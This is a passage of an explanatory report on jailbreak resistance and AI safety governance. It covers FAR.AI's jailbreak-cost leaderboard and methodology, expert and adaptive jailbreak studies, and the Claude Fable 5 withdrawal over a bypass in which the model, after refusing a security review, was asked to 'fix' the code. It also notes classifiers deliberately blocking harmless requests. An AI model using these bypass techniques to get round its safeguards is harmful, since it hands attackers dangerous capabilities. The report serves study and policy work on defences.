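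Critics object that a company should not set its own safety standards, interpret them and judge whether it has met them. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post published the day the news about Opus 4 emerged, stresses that company safety policies are voluntary and that the United States has no binding rules for the most advanced models. The objection gained force in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its policy. Williams and Freund recount that the first version had committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions, and that flexibility is the new version's basic design principle.

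The critics can point to the Opus 4 decision as an example. Anthropic's policy required robustness, and the company specified what that meant in the same report in which it declared the requirement met. That meaning may be sensible, but a criterion defined at the time of release constrains the decision less than one defined beforehand.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, replied in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had said explicitly that it might drop key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones. He granted that people could easily have taken the policy for a binding promise. Anthropic also argues that nobody knows enough to write precise rules in advance, and that a very strict reading would impose burdens out of proportion to the benefit. This is a fair argument against false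 precision, but it is not a reason for the company itself to judge whether it has met its imprecise standard.

Version 3.4 largely concedes that point. It acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what good risk assessment is, and says third parties should ideally decide which arguments are adequate. For now, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the assessment is adequate. The board and the company's oversight trust learn of the decision afterwards, and have to approve it only if the case relies heavily on the risks other companies' models already pose. Outside review is required only if the trust asks for it, or if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and leaves out important information.

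## Putting a price on a jailbreak

Someone whom Claude refuses can try another company's model, so public safety depends partly on whichever capable model available to attackers has the weakest safeguards. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, ranked four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) explains the method and proposes a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a model must withstand combinations of well-known jailbreak techniques in the areas of weapons and cyberattacks. This doesn't require experimental defences, because other developers already use the necessary ones in their products.

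### How the search worked

FAR.AI collected 67 techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, for example inside a story, and 21 add something persuasive, such as a false claim of authority. Another 17 disguise the text, and the remaining six are fixed follow-up messages. Each attack combines one of the 23 with a selection of the others, so more than 100 million attacks are possible.

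A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500. FAR.AI ran them all against each model in five areas: chemical threats, biological threats, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks.

1. Each attack was tried on eight harmful requests per area, and went forward in an area if at least four succeeded.
2. Surviving attacks faced 24 new requests in that area and had to succeed on half.
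3. The rest faced all 72 requests for the area. An attack that succeeded on at least 75% of them counted as a universal jailbreak.

For an attack to count as a success, three automated graders had to agree that the answer complied, was relevant and contained enough harmful detail. Compared with human judgements of 600 answers, they wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. At those rates, an attack that really worked on 95% of requests would score about 73% and fall short of the threshold, so the published counts are probably too low.

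The graders did not check whether the answers were correct. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* describes a study in which jailbreaking cut a model's accuracy by up to 92%, but newer research found almost no loss in recent models.

### Two models failed and two passed

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
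|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Estimated to exceed $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Estimated to exceed $14,200 |

These jailbreaks are universal in at least one of the five areas, but not necessarily all. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) says that $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every area tested. This claim is hard to reconcile with the paper, which found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

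The biology result also suggests that the other weaknesses are avoidable. The expert had found ten universal biology jailbreaks for the previous version, Grok 4.3, but none for Grok 4.5. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, told The Cognitive Revolution that developers had all started with biology and that safeguards take about a year to mature. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, for instance, had been in use since May 2025.

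### What an unsuccessful search shows

The $14,200 is a statistical estimate, not the amount FAR.AI spent. Spending a sum without finding a jailbreak doesn't mean that finding one costs at least that much on average, as the costs of the Grok search show.

Timm and colleagues do not report a cost per attempt, but 63 jailbreaks at $58 each come to about $3,650. The first round took 40,000 attempts (1,000 attacks, each tried on 40 requests), so an attempt cost roughly 9 cents and an attack $3.65. Suppose that one attack in 500 is universal for some other model with the same prices. Finding one would cost about $1,830 on average. Yet a search of 1,000 attacks would cost $3,650, twice that average, and still find nothing about 14% of the time.

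Treating all the money spent as a lower bound on an attacker's cost gives only about 63% confidence. By the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that fewer than three attacks in 1,000 are universal, so an attacker would need to try at least 334 on average to find one. The lower bound at 95% confidence is therefore a third of the money spent, or about $1,220 here.

Timm and colleagues use the rule of three, but their figure is higher because it also depends on how often the attacker tests each attack. One of their two imagined attackers tests every attack 103 times. For 334 attacks that makes about 34,400 attempts, so $14,200 works out to 41 cents per attempt. The other attacker drops an attack unless it succeeds on at least four of the first eight requests. Against a model that resists nearly everything, this attacker would need only about 2,700 attempts to test 334 attacks, which would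 cost $1,100 at the same price per attempt.

The paper nevertheless gives $14,200 for both attackers. Early screening cut the typical cost for Gemini from $3,300 to $393, so it should save money against Fable 5 as well. The lower bound for an efficient attacker therefore seems to be nearer $1,100 per area. The ranking would stay the same, since the same attacker spends $102 to $206 per area on Grok where the search found a jailbreak. But the search would then establish a gap of roughly five to eleven times, not the "more than a hundredfold" that FAR.AI announced, though the true gap could still be that large.

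Even a correct bound applies only to the average cost. If a jailbreak takes 334 attacks on average, about one attacker in ten will succeed within the first 33. The bound also doesn't cover techniques outside FAR.AI's collection. Within the collection, the rule of three works well because the program drew attacks at random, but the bound still allows 0.3% of the 100 million combinations, or 300,000, to be working jailbreaks.

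### Hours of expert work

The UK's AI Security Institute measures how long its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) compared two models released six months apart. The team needed about ten minutes for the first, using a public attack it already knew, and more than seven hours for the second. It eventually broke every system it tested.

Expert time reflects the skill and adaptation that a random search leaves out, but it is hard to reproduce, and Davies calls it a rough metric. Another team might be slower, and the institute's own attackers keep improving, so seven hours this year may represent a stronger defence than seven hours last year. The time also depends on the request. One model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful topics.

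The two measures can give different results for the same model. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but The Decoder reports that the institute took six hours to develop one that worked on every malicious cyber request it tried. At an invented wage of $200 an hour, six hours of an expert's time costs $1,200, less than a tenth of $14,200. OpenAI updated the safeguards afterwards, so FAR.AI may have tested a stronger version.

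GPT-5.6 Sol, which passed FAR.AI's test, had a similar history. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing, often within hours. Its testers could see the exact rules, the safety monitor's reasoning and live feedback from the classifiers, none of which a real attacker would have. OpenAI worked to block these jailbreaks before launch, and FAR.AI tested the model the week after. The two results are therefore compatible, but the institute expects further testing to find similar jailbreaks. Gleave estimates that a determined expert would need weeks to break the strongest models.

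OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics chip) to search for universal jailbreaks automatically. Even at an illustrative $1 an hour, that is about 50 times FAR.AI's $14,200. With blocking switched off, the best jailbreak from this search barely reduced the model's success rate on a set of cybersecurity tasks, from 83.6% to 83.0%. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0% of the tasks at first and none after OpenAI's repairs.

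### Attacks that learn from refusals

FAR.AI used only fixed attacks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested both fixed and adaptive attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, with another language model as the attacker. The study used 7,826 harmful requests on topics from fraud to misinformation. An answer counted as harmful only if at least four of five judge models classified it that way.

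Fixed disguises, such as encoding the request, succeeded in 0.04% of about 47,000 attempts against Fable 5 and 0.17% against Opus 4.8. An adaptive attack that tried several rewordings and developed the most promising ones succeeded on 5.0% of requests against Fable 5 and 8.5% against Opus 4.8, usually within one or two rounds of rewriting.

This doesn't contradict FAR.AI's result for Fable 5, because Franco counted success on single requests, not universal jailbreaks, and most of the topics lay outside FAR.AI's five areas. On cybersecurity, which both studies covered, the adaptive attack succeeded on 0.6% of requests against Fable 5 and 11.4% against Opus 4.8, for which FAR.AI had also found no universal jailbreak. An attacker who needs one answer may therefore get it from a model that passes the standard.

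Fable 5's advantage came partly from not replying to some prompts. Among the prompts that each model answered, the adaptive attack worked about equally often, 9.7% of the time for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. Franco later added Fable 5.1, which did worse than Fable 5. Persuasively rewording each request just once succeeded 7.6% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 0.4% against Fable 5. The attacking model had changed between the two tests, which may explain part of the difference, but a deployer should not assume that a new version is at least as hard to break as the old one.

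### Counting computation

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures an attack by the number of arithmetic operations it requires. The idea comes from cryptography, where a system's strength is the work needed to break it. The count includes the operations used to run the target model, any model that writes the attacks, and the judge that checks the answers.

The tests covered small open-weight models and allowed up to ten tries per request. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, on 200 harmful requests.

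| Attack | Average computation per request by the time half had succeeded (trillions of operations) | Success within ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 22.8 | 94% |
| Another model rewrites the prompt | 38.9 | 97% |
| Search guided by the target's gradients | 399.7 | 73% |

The attack that used the most computation was the least successful, so a developer who tested only with that one would greatly overestimate how much computation an attacker needs. An attack can also succeed at similar rates on two models even when one takes much more computation to break. Fixed templates succeeded on 99% of requests against a version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters and on 94% against the larger model in the table, but the larger model took 2.8 times as much computation to break.

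Extra safety training had mixed effects on another model, Qwen3-4B. It raised the computation needed for the rewriting attack from 31.3 to 44.8 trillion operations, but the gradient attack succeeded on half the requests after the training, which it had never done before.

Unlike a price in dollars, a count of operations stays the same when computing gets cheaper. But it falls when somebody invents a more efficient attack, and it leaves out human effort. It is also hard to calculate for a closed model, because it depends on the number of parameters, which the developer may keep secret.

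### Who pays the price

FAR.AI's prices are for an attacker who already has its toolkit, so they are too low for someone who would have to build one. They are also too high for a skilled attacker. Of the expert's 500 attacks on Grok 4.5, 77% were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones. At 9 cents an attempt, the expert would have spent about $5 on first-round queries for each universal jailbreak. Anyone who copies the expert's choices would get the same lower price, and the price will keep falling as public tools improve.

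The prices also leave out the cost of replacing banned accounts, which the safety case by Clymer and colleagues includes. That cost could matter to somebody sending thousands of harmful requests, though Gleave thinks bans do little at present because resellers offer cheap access.

The larger problem is that one person can pay for a discovery that many people use. If 100 attackers split the $14,200 cost of finding a jailbreak, each would pay $142. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. They also warn that researchers with no good way to report a jailbreak may sell or publish it.

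How long a shared jailbreak stays useful depends on how quickly the developer learns of it and fixes it. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for such reports, but their bounty programmes require confidentiality. Someone who reports a jailbreak to one of them may therefore not be free to warn other companies whose models have the same weakness.

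A deployer can use the price of a jailbreak as an acceptance criterion only by comparing it with a particular attacker's budget. RAND's amateur attackers, who have up to $1,000, could afford the average search for a jailbreak of Grok or Gemini. The attacker in Clymer and colleagues' safety case has up to $30,000, so even a bound of $14,200 would not rule that attacker out. The price also does not measure how much harm a jailbreak allows, and Anthropic notes that there is no agreed severity rating for this.

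### A floor that a model can fail

Timm and colleagues accept most of these limits. They call the standard a minimum and say passing it does not make a model secure. They left out adaptive attacks because running them on every combination and request would have cost too much, and they plan to extend the standard.

This is a good defence of using the standard to reject models. A single universal jailbreak made from public techniques shows a serious gap in a model's safeguards, and FAR.AI found dozens for Grok 4.5. Passing the standard is a much weaker reason to accept a model, since the institute's experts broke GPT-5.5 and pre-release versions of GPT-5.6 Sol within hours. Passing may also come to mean less as developers train their safeguards against these 67 techniques.

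The standard also sets no limit on how many legitimate requests a model may refuse, so a model that refused every question would meet it. When FAR.AI sent its harmful requests without any jailbreak, Fable 5's outer safeguards blocked every one before the model could answer. But when Gleave asked how sake is fermented, the safeguards classified it as a biology question and passed it to an older model.

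## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that in July 2026 FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5. A month earlier, the US government had forced Anthropic to withdraw the model because of a much narrower bypass. The public argument that followed was mostly about whether the bypass mattered, and neither side could cite a published criterion that would have settled it.

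Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model, which finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations, its partners in Project Glasswing, for defending software. Fable 5 was for general use, so its safeguards had to keep attackers from using the capabilities available in Mythos 5.

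At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #3* quotes the letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before sending either model abroad or giving any foreign national access, even inside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody.

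Mythos 5 came back first, on 26 June. It was available to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### What the Amazon researchers did

Researchers at Amazon found the bypass. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, appears to be the only outside expert who read their report, and Mowshowitz reproduces her account. The researchers took open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and added new code containing vulnerabilities they had planted. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and an Opus model to review it for security problems, and Fable 5 refused. Then they asked the models to fix the code. This worked, and the researchers took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that tested the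 repairs.

Anyone can find where a flaw was by comparing the code before and after its repair. In principle, an attacker could have somebody else's program "fixed" and then attack unrepaired copies. A script that tests a repair can also come close to being an attack, since it may have to try what the repair should prevent. That probably explains why Moussouris mentions only test scripts, while Anthropic says Fable 5 in one case produced code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability.

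### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same evening, objected that the letter gave no details and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. The company had seen a demonstration of the technique finding a few minor vulnerabilities, which it said other public models could find without any bypass.

Later tests supported this. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. These were Anthropic's own tests, but Moussouris also saw no advantage for Fable 5 in the Amazon report. More than 100 security specialists and executives made a similar point in an open letter, according to The Decoder's *The US government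 may be asking Anthropic the impossible*.

Anthropic also defended its decision to release the model. It had red-teamed the safeguards for thousands of hours with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private firms, and no tester had found a universal jailbreak. It had never promised to prevent all narrow ones. Its plan was to make universal jailbreaks very hard to develop, keep any other jailbreaks narrow, and catch misuse through monitoring, for which it stores customers' data for 30 days. Anthropic argued that if one narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, developers could release almost no new models.

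The company had good support for this last point. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof, published that same month by Apostol Vassilev of NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the directive. The proof rules out perfect resistance as a criterion, but it does not establish how hard a bypass should be.

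AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* added that the directive hurt defenders. Attackers now exploit newly reported flaws faster, and many independent developers rely on AI coding tools to keep up. Many of those developers are not US citizens.

### The administration's case

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the fullest public account of the administration's side, reported in the Tribune's *US Govt's export controls on Anthropic tied to safety fix*. He said that a tester trusted by both Anthropic and the government had come forward with a jailbreak, and that the administration asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei "refused". Sacks argued that because Anthropic had itself promoted Mythos as a "cyberweapon" that needed regulation, a jailbreak that let people operate such a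 weapon had to be serious.

Other officials objected to the company's conduct. One blamed its "recklessness" in responding to the report (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The Decoder relays two more complaints, first made to Axios, that Anthropic released Fable 5 without waiting for a clearinghouse planned under a presidential order of 2 June, and that it knew a jailbreak could occur. The second complaint would apply to any developer. The refusal to withdraw the model is harder to defend, and even Mowshowitz, who thinks there was no jailbreak, believes Anthropic should have taken Fable down.

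Mowshowitz also relays a better argument for the government than its officials made. An escape matters even when it does no harm, as when a bear gets out of its cage and only eats two flowers. He accepts this reasoning in general but denies that anything had escaped here.

The Amazon test could not show who was right, because the flaws in its code were too easy to find to separate the strongest model from weaker ones. Anthropic's comparison establishes that the technique gave an attacker nothing new on this code, but not what the technique would have elicited from Fable 5 on code with a flaw that only Mythos 5 can find.

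Mowshowitz proposes an experiment to test whether the Amazon technique gives attackers more help than weaker models already do. It would use real, unpatched software in which Mythos found and exploited a flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. People who don't know where the flaw is would try to exploit it with Fable 5 and the Amazon technique, and others would try with the two weaker models. If the first group does no better than the second, the technique adds nothing.

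### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Anthropic's claim that the bypass was minor also rests on how it sets its classifiers. They block requests that look dangerous, ambiguous requests, and some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this last group the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier release.

An example with invented numbers shows how the margin helps. Suppose a classifier scores each request for danger from 0 to 100, and requests scoring 60 or more are harmful. If the threshold is 60, a jailbreak that makes requests look 15 points safer lets through harmful requests scoring up to 75. If the threshold is 40, the same jailbreak only lets through requests scoring below 55, which are harmless. If the threshold is 20, even a 30-point jailbreak only lets through requests scoring below 50. But with a threshold of 20, the classifier also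 blocks harmless requests from well-meaning users when they score between 20 and 60.

A real jailbreak may not lower every score equally. Anthropic uses the term "narrow harmful jailbreak" for one that gets past the whole margin by completely disguising a particular harmful task. On 30 June, Anthropic held that every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 had reached only requests in the margin or, at most, ambiguous ones.

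In July, Anthropic published the categories behind the classifiers.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known professionals |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many, block a large fraction as safety margin |
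| Benign | Debugging, fixing simple or already identified flaws | Allow, apart from false positives |

Finding vulnerabilities falls into two of these categories. It is high-risk if other widely available models could not find the flaw, and low-risk if they could. But a classifier can hardly tell which applies from a request to fix some code, because nobody knows what flaw the code contains until the model has looked. A classifier that also reads the answer has a better chance, though it would have to judge how hard the flaw would have been for other models to find. The administration's worry therefore has more substance than the comparison with weaker models suggests.

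### The new classifier and its price

During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. In the rest, Anthropic says, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tried the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong.

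The 99% figure applies to one known technique. The twelve defences against injection and jailbreaks showed that a defence's success against a known attack is little evidence that it will stop a reworded version.

The repair also keeps almost nothing from an attacker on the Amazon code. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, which can find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration, according to Anthropic's own tests. The block is useful mainly if the technique would also have worked on harder flaws, a possibility the original test left open.

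Anthropic concedes that the new classifier flags ordinary programmers' harmless coding and debugging requests more often, but gives no rate. Resilient Cyber's author triggered the safeguards while looking up research on jailbreaks for an article, and Fable 5 passed the question to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic can widen or narrow the margin. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a later adjustment after which far fewer harmless biology questions trigger the classifier.

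### Two scales for severity

Anthropic concluded from the dispute that developers had no agreed way to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, and that governments had no agreed way to decide when to step in. It began drafting a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published the first version, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), in July. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, released its Jailbreak Rating Framework 1.0. Both cover only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks.

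The two scales use nearly the same four axes. The scores below are the Forum's, as described in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Tom's Hardware).

| Axis (Anthropic's name, if different) | Scores 0 | Scores 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models and tools | About as capable as the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope (breadth) | Works for one action or target only | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack without redesign |
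| Ease of deployment (ease of weaponization) | An expert has to steer it | A novice gets an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery (discoverability) | Takes a great deal of money, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The Forum groups the first two axes as severity and the last two as likelihood, then adds them to get a rating from low to critical. Capability gain sets both a minimum and a maximum for the rating. Anthropic also adds the scores on its four axes, and the sum determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the level, for instance if no fix is in sight or if the jailbreak combines dangerously with another, but they cannot lower it.

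In Anthropic's draft, a technique with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0, regardless of other factors. Simply adding points could rank a technique that does no extra harm above one that does. On the Forum's points, a well-known trick that any novice can use for many kinds of attack, but that yields only what a free tool already offers, would score 0 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 out of 12. A secret technique that unlocks a model's full abilities for a few experts might score 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7. The well-known trick does no extra harm because extra harm is roughly the capability gain multiplied by how widely and easily people can use the technique, and its gain is zero.

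The Forum wants developers to handle a finding that scores zero through their ordinary policies and existing security ratings rather than ignore it. It is taking comments until 21 December and, Tom's Hardware reports, advises against relying on the framework before then.

### Rating the Amazon finding

Both scales came after the dispute, so the scores here are estimates. They use the Forum's points.

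| Axis | Evidence | On Anthropic's view | On the administration's view | Disputed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models did the same; effect on harder flaws unknown | 0 | 1 to 3 | Yes |
| Capability scope | Several flaws, but one kind of task | 1 | 1 | Hardly |
| Ease of deployment | One plain request, then several manual steps | 1 | 2 | Partly |
| Ease of discovery | An everyday request to a coding model | 3 | 3 | No |
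| Result | | Zero gain, so left to ordinary procedures | 7 to 9 out of 12 | |

Under the CJS draft, Anthropic's view also gives CJS-0, and any gain above zero would make the other three axes matter again. The two sides therefore disagree only about the first row. The scales don't resolve that disagreement, but they show what the two sides would have had to test.

The discoverability axis can also assign conflicting scores to the same technique. Anthropic's draft gives a technique zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and the maximum score if it is so easy to find that it is effectively public. On 12 June, the Amazon technique arguably met both criteria.

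### A baseline that rises with every release

Both scales measure harm against what attackers can already get elsewhere. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in very widely used logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw then would have been severe. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would score zero today, even though the model's behaviour is the same.

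AI companies make this difficult because they keep raising the baseline themselves. Suppose jailbreaking each new model lets attackers do 10% more than they could with the best tools already available. No single jailbreak looks like a large gain, but after ten releases attackers can do about 2.6 times as much as at the start. A careless company can also weaken the standard for every other company. Once it offers a dangerous ability without safeguards, a jailbreak that unlocks the same ability in a competitor's model scores zero, and if the careless release is an open-weight model, nobody can withdraw it.

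Anthropic avoided this problem in biology by counting harm beyond what attackers could have done with the tools available in 2023. The industry had not agreed on a baseline, and the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice an open question.

There are reasonable arguments for the moving baseline. Blocking what anyone can get elsewhere protects nobody and hinders defenders, and a baseline fixed in 2021 would have companies treating Log4Shell as a secret forever. Unlike in biology, defenders in software can also use the same models to find and repair flaws. Anthropic cites the security community's long-held view that finding and responsibly disclosing vulnerabilities helps defenders more than attackers.

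The scales were built for deciding how urgently to fix a particular jailbreak, and this defence works for that purpose. It works less well for deciding whether to release a model, because that decision must also account for how far the baseline has already risen. A developer could use the moving baseline for the first decision and a fixed one for the second.

### Scales written by the companies they rate

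Anthropic drafted its scale weeks after the government had accused it of playing down a jailbreak. Judged on Anthropic's own evidence, that jailbreak gets the scale's lowest possible rating. Tom's Hardware called the Forum's version "strikingly similar" but could not confirm whether Anthropic was involved in it. Resilient Cyber warns that a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates will have the same credibility problem as software vendors who score their own flaws. It would prefer the scale to be run by an organisation such as OWASP, a security non-profit that is developing a broader scoring system for AI. Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of that project.

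In Anthropic's favour, it drafted the scale with partners including Amazon, whose researchers reported the bypass, and published the draft early to invite criticism. Companies also hold most of the test data that any scale would need.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would take this job away from the companies. NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would set hazard levels for AI, with required safeguards for each, and publish them within six months. The proposal bases these levels on the categories the United States already uses for nuclear facilities and for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. This would remove the companies' conflict of interest but would not by itself guarantee good judgement, since in June a government department acted without giving the company written evidence.

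Experience in software security is a warning about any such scale. CVSS, which inspired Anthropic's system, has scored software flaws from 0 to 10 for nearly two decades. Resilient Cyber cites research in which fixing flaws by CVSS severity alone worked no better than picking them at random, and reports that the US cybersecurity agency has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS. A flaw's score doesn't account for the system the flaw is in, and a jailbreak that is a nuisance in a customer-service chatbot is an emergency in an agent that can change a hospital's records. According to Kumari in *Explained*, Microsoft, a Forum member, holds that incidents should be judged by their consequences and not by the technique alone.

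### Narrow bypasses in combination

A serious cyberattack takes several steps, and an attacker could use a different narrow jailbreak for each. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider even narrow jailbreaks dangerous in high-risk areas. If an attack has five steps, and for each there is an independent 50% chance that somebody has found a bypass, the chance that all five can be bypassed is about 3%. If the chance for each step rises to 90%, the chance for all five rises to about 59%, even though each bypass could still get a low score for breadth.

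Anthropic's draft partly allows for this by letting assessors raise the level when findings combine, but assessors can only combine findings they know about. Monitoring addresses this better, since someone who chains five bypasses sends more suspicious requests than someone who uses one. It is unclear how well monitoring works, because an attacker can spread the steps across several companies' models, so that each company sees only some of them.

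### The unpublished testing framework

The executive order of 2 June asks developers to give the federal government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary. President Trump had called off the signing of an earlier version because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

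The White House finished the framework for these tests by the beginning of August but did not publish it. Outsiders don't know what standards it sets, whether a narrow bypass would count as a failure, or what baseline it uses. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or say who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted its Astra model, and he called the process "productive". The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, urged the White House to release the framework. The framework was still secret in November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

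Earlier access alone might not have prevented the dispute over Fable 5, since the government had helped red-team its safeguards before the launch. As part of the settlement, Anthropic promised designated agencies expanded early access to its models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. The government lifted the controls after receiving both these promises and the new classifier, so it is hard to tell which persuaded it. According to Bove, Lutnick said only that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

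Customers have the least information to plan with. A hospital that used Fable 5 to draft its letters would have lost access on a Friday evening without warning, and it cannot look up whether a similar finding would lead to another withdrawal today. Until it can, the hospital would be wise to keep another company's model ready.

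## European law and the duty to define acceptable risk

The European Union's rules are public and binding, unlike the US framework for testing models before release, which is voluntary and has secret standards. The EU AI Act has been in force since August 2024, though its duties start on different dates. It regulates high-risk systems, such as software that decides which emergency patients a hospital treats first, and the most capable general-purpose models, whose misuse or failure could cause harm on a large scale. The Act sets no figure for acceptable risk in either group, so companies have to work out what is acceptable and be ready to defend their answer to a regulator.

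### An "appropriate" level of security

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Robustness concerns errors and faults, while cybersecurity concerns outsiders who exploit a system's weaknesses to change how it works, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page. The two overlap because a model's outputs can change unexpectedly for adversarial or innocent reasons, as *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. For example, if the triage software misreads an oddly worded complaint, this is a robustness problem if the patient was confused, but a security problem if the patient deliberately worded it that way to be seen sooner.

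The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must take measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and contain several kinds of attack. For the triage software, they could look like this:

- Data poisoning: someone adds false records to the training data, and the software learns to rank chest pain too low.
- Model poisoning: the provider builds on a pre-trained model in which somebody has hidden a fault.
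- Evasion: a patient finds wording that always puts them at the front of the queue.
- Confidentiality attacks: an outsider queries the software to find out whose records it learned from.

The instructions for use must also state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. Article 15 does not require them to state an attack success rate. Another article requires them to state the level of cybersecurity that the provider tested, but does not prescribe a measure. A hospital choosing between two triage systems may therefore be able to compare their accuracy but not their security.

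### A standard that is still a draft

Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, should help define "appropriate". Data Protection Report (2026) explains that a standard creates a "presumption of conformity" once the EU has published it in its Official Journal, so regulators assume that a provider who follows it has met the corresponding duty. *Harmonised standards in support of AI Act* lists five foundational standards in preparation, including one on cybersecurity and one on risk management.

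CEN-CENELEC's draft cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*, appeared in May 2026, with publication planned for 12 January 2027. The public could comment until 15 July, according to the German standards body DIN (2026). To save time, CEN and CENELEC have allowed drafts for the AI Act to skip the final vote if the comment stage goes well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) acknowledges that any comments would then have to wait for the next version.

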